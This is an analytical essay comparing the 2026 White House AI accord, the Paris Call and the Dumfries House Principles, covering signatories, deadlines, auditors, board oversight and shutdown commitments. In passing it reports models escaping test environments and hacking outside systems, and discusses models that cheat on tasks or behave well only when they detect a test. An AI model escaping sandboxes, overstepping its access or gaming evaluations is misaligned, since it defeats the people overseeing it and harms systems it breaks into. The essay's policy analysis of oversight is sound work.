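In April, after Anthropic's change, Google DeepMind also tightened part of its framework. It raised the security it requires for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders, well-resourced criminal groups and other non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, judges the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. The update does not contradict the reviewers' finding, because a company can strengthen its security while weakening its commitment to pause.

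## The White House accord and the Paris Call: different signatories in 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text about how companies should oversee their frontier models. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some reports name SpaceX as the sixth signatory.) Anthropic made this joint promise seven months after dropping its own promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a declaration in Paris, as did Microsoft, which had not signed the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Paris declaration.

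### Four layers of oversight

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each signatory should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
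2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The line about break-ins follows several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

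The outside auditor and the board committee could fill a gap, since seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got no points for internal audit. A board committee also gives an auditor somebody to approach when the chief executive won't listen, as INPO's president did at Peach Bottom. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, and another internal team would have helped only if somebody above the executives had heard from it.

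The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly wrote the first draft. Stan traces the idea to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Semafor and Politico both reported this from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Like the utilities that helped write the Climate Challenge rules, Meta is unlikely to have proposed anything it expected to find difficult.

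Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have explained publicly why it did not sign. They may have objected to the text, wanted more time for legal review, or thought an accord on frontier models was less relevant to them than to OpenAI.

### The deadlines

The September text set no dates. On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to lead it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The next day, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force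 starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force had told AI companies to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) includes the list the White House published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
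|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which was hard with many of the 2023 White House promises, but they are much less useful for catching one that does little. The list does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must be allowed to see, or whether anyone will publish the findings. It also sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a review that takes two years.

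The steps are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards to audit against. They write those standards themselves, so a company whose standard is to record every serious incident could pass its audit after a year with fifty such incidents, provided it had recorded them all. Responsible Care's outside certification had the same weakness.

The first deadline will change very little for some signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have staff who test models for danger, so they may only need to rename an existing team. A thorough outside audit would be a real change for xAI, which in 2025 replaced a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards with a much weaker one.

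Reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself "nonbinding", and Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary. "Voluntary" seems more accurate, since there is no known penalty for missing a deadline.

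The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Such cooperation between competitors can prompt a cartel investigation, as joint rules among soy traders did in Brazil. A federal case over these meetings seems unlikely, because the American government helped arrange the accord and the head of an agency that enforces competition law helps lead the task force. The companies could still face a private lawsuit or an investigation abroad.

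### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers on November 9, some of them by video. Ten companies and six countries backed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on the first day. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

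The list has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original signatories and says the declaration remains open to others. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies, without explanation. The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

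Under the Paris Call, companies that develop frontier models promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to have a way to shut a model down, even during training or when it is used only internally. None of the accord's four layers is this specific about shutdowns. All the signatories agree to publish their evaluation results in a common format, except for sensitive findings. They also agree to work on shared methods for testing models and for warning one another about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

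Several of these promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that allows outsiders very little access could argue that it already complies. The accord is firmer on this point because it calls for every signatory to have an outside auditor or evaluator.

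The promise to shut models down covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies that other people have downloaded. This matters for signatories such as Mistral that publish model weights. For these models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so how much they must do depends on the country. In the European Union, the AI Act already obliges Mistral to manage the risks of its most capable models. The American government has no comparable standards that OpenAI must meet, so the promise adds little in the United States until the government adopts some.

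### The Dumfries House Principles

A third text appeared on December 4. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards. According to LaCasse, the talks produced ten principles, including keeping humans in control and making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) also lists prudence at the frontier, concern for the environment and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

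It is doubtful whether these principles have signatories. The foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff contributed. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also reports that the companies helped develop them, but LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the companies signatories. The distinction matters little in practice because the principles set no deadlines or tests, which makes them closer to a statement of values than to a commitment that a company could break.

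### Who joined what

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | No | Contributed |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Contributed |
| Amazon | No | No | Contributed |
| Mistral, Cohere | No | Signed | Not named |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | No | No | Not named |

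A company missing from the record is not necessarily a holdout. The White House accord came out of a lunch for American executives, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have refused it. It is also unclear whether Google and Meta were invited to sign in Paris. The Ditchley Foundation mentions "other major technology companies" without naming them, so Meta or xAI may also have contributed to the principles.

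### Whether companies choose the cheapest pledge

With several pledges on offer, a company could sign the easiest one and get most of the credit. Suppose the first pledge a company joins brings good publicity worth 5, and a second adds only 1 because the public has already formed its opinion. Keeping a strict pledge subtracts 4, and keeping a weak one subtracts 2. If only the strict pledge exists, the company signs it and comes out 1 ahead. If the weak pledge is also available, the company signs only that one and comes out 3 ahead, because signing both would leave it at most 2 ahead, even if the strict pledge's precautions also satisfied the weak one.

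Meta fits this account best. It refused the European code, which would have held it to detailed promises backed by law, and then drafted an accord without penalties. But it refused the code more than a year before the accord existed, so the accord did not cause the refusal. xAI also partly fits, because it accepted only the code's safety chapter.

The account does not explain the other companies' choices well. Google signed the whole European code and must already give the AI Office risk reports and prompt notice of serious incidents. The Paris Call would have added little to its burden, yet Google did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted the European code and published safety frameworks, so most of the accord's commitments should have been easy for them to meet, except possibly the board committee. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed every text, including the strictest.

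Political considerations may explain some of these choices. A signature pleases the government that asked for it but may annoy another, and a company that sells to governments has reason to care about both. An American company might therefore join Trump's accord but avoid a French declaration that the US government had not signed. Politics does not explain the whole pattern either, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed both and Microsoft signed only the French one. The safest conclusion is that the burden of the commitments influenced Meta's choices, and that the public evidence does not explain the rest.

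### Whether overlapping pledges widen coverage

A more hopeful view is that each new text adds developers that had not signed the others. Zuckerberg said he wanted an accord that "the whole industry could come to". Together, the accord and the Paris Call include every Western developer in the table except Amazon, though neither does alone.

However, the three texts brought in no frontier developer that had not already signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. Of the fifteen companies they name, ten had signed the Seoul text. The other five are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, which all joined through the Paris Call. Black Forest Labs and Synthesia specialise in images and video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have made. Coverage has narrowed by one measure, since the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and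 01.AI, are on none of the 2026 lists.

Counting signatories also hides differences in what they promised, and each precaution covers only the companies that accepted it. Meta and xAI have agreed to hire an outside auditor, but they have not joined the promise to build a way to shut their models down. Microsoft has joined the shutdown promise but has not agreed to hire an auditor, although it has made a qualified offer to support outside evaluation.

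New pledges could still lead existing members to do more. The accord's audits and board committees go beyond the Seoul text, and its first dates fall only three months after the signing. But the accord leaves out the most demanding Seoul promise, to stop when a risk becomes intolerable. The Paris Call has no shared risk limits either, and although it requires signatories to be able to shut a model down, it does not specify when they should. Mistral signed the Call without having published the framework it owed under the Seoul commitments. If governments welcome new signatures without checking whether companies kept their earlier commitments, a company can easily look cooperative by signing again.

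### Arguments for and against the accord

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers private solutions over regulation.

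The people who signed or promoted the accord disagree about how much it settles. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and so did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants developers to slow down. Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished.

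Speed is a better argument for the accord. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce its rules for these models until August 2026. The accord also includes Meta and xAI. If both have competent auditors in place by New Year, the accord will have achieved something the European code has not.

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports. The same complaint applies to the accord. Trump can embarrass a company that breaks its word, and his administration can put pressure on it in other ways, but a company cannot know in advance what the penalty for a violation would be or whether anyone would notice. The administration may also be reluctant to announce that self-policing has failed after praising it as "tremendous".

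The auditors are a further weakness. AI Frontiers' objection to developers hiring their own referees applies here, since each company will choose and presumably pay its auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want the contract renewed. The studies of Responsible Care found that outside certification had no discernible average effect on members' emissions or accidents. Auditors of AI companies might do better if they test the models themselves, but the accord lets them assess the companies' controls and doesn't specify how.

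Critics may also fear that the accord will take the place of a law. Maxwell and colleagues' argument that the public loses nothing by accepting voluntary measures does not apply here, because the six signatories can withdraw theirs. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. As of early December, Congress had not required outside review of frontier models.

Pressure for legislation is growing. LaCasse reports that lawmakers expect new debates on AI safety in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their views on regulation, and Bill Gates has asked Congress for a separate AI regulator. The companies agreed to deadlines a month after the midterm elections, which fits the theory that companies do more voluntarily when the threat of legislation is stronger. The task force's 120-day timetable, which runs out in mid-February,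 explains the timing equally well.

### What could show an effect

Researchers cannot yet measure what the accord has achieved, because its first deadline is December 31. Even after that, comparing the signatories' models with one another would not show the accord's effect. If an outside tester gave two signatories' models the same tasks, and one cheated in 1 percent of runs and the other in 50 percent, signing could not explain the gap, because both companies signed. The lower rate might come from training methods that the company would have used anyway, or from a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

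Cheating would be an imperfect measure of the accord. A company could set up all four layers of oversight and still sell a model that cheats, if its auditor reports the problem and its board accepts the risk. A more useful test would compare models from before the signing with models released after January 2027, both for the signatories and for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, to see how much each group changed. Six signatories would still be a small sample, and a change in one company's training methods could easily have a larger effect than its auditor's work.
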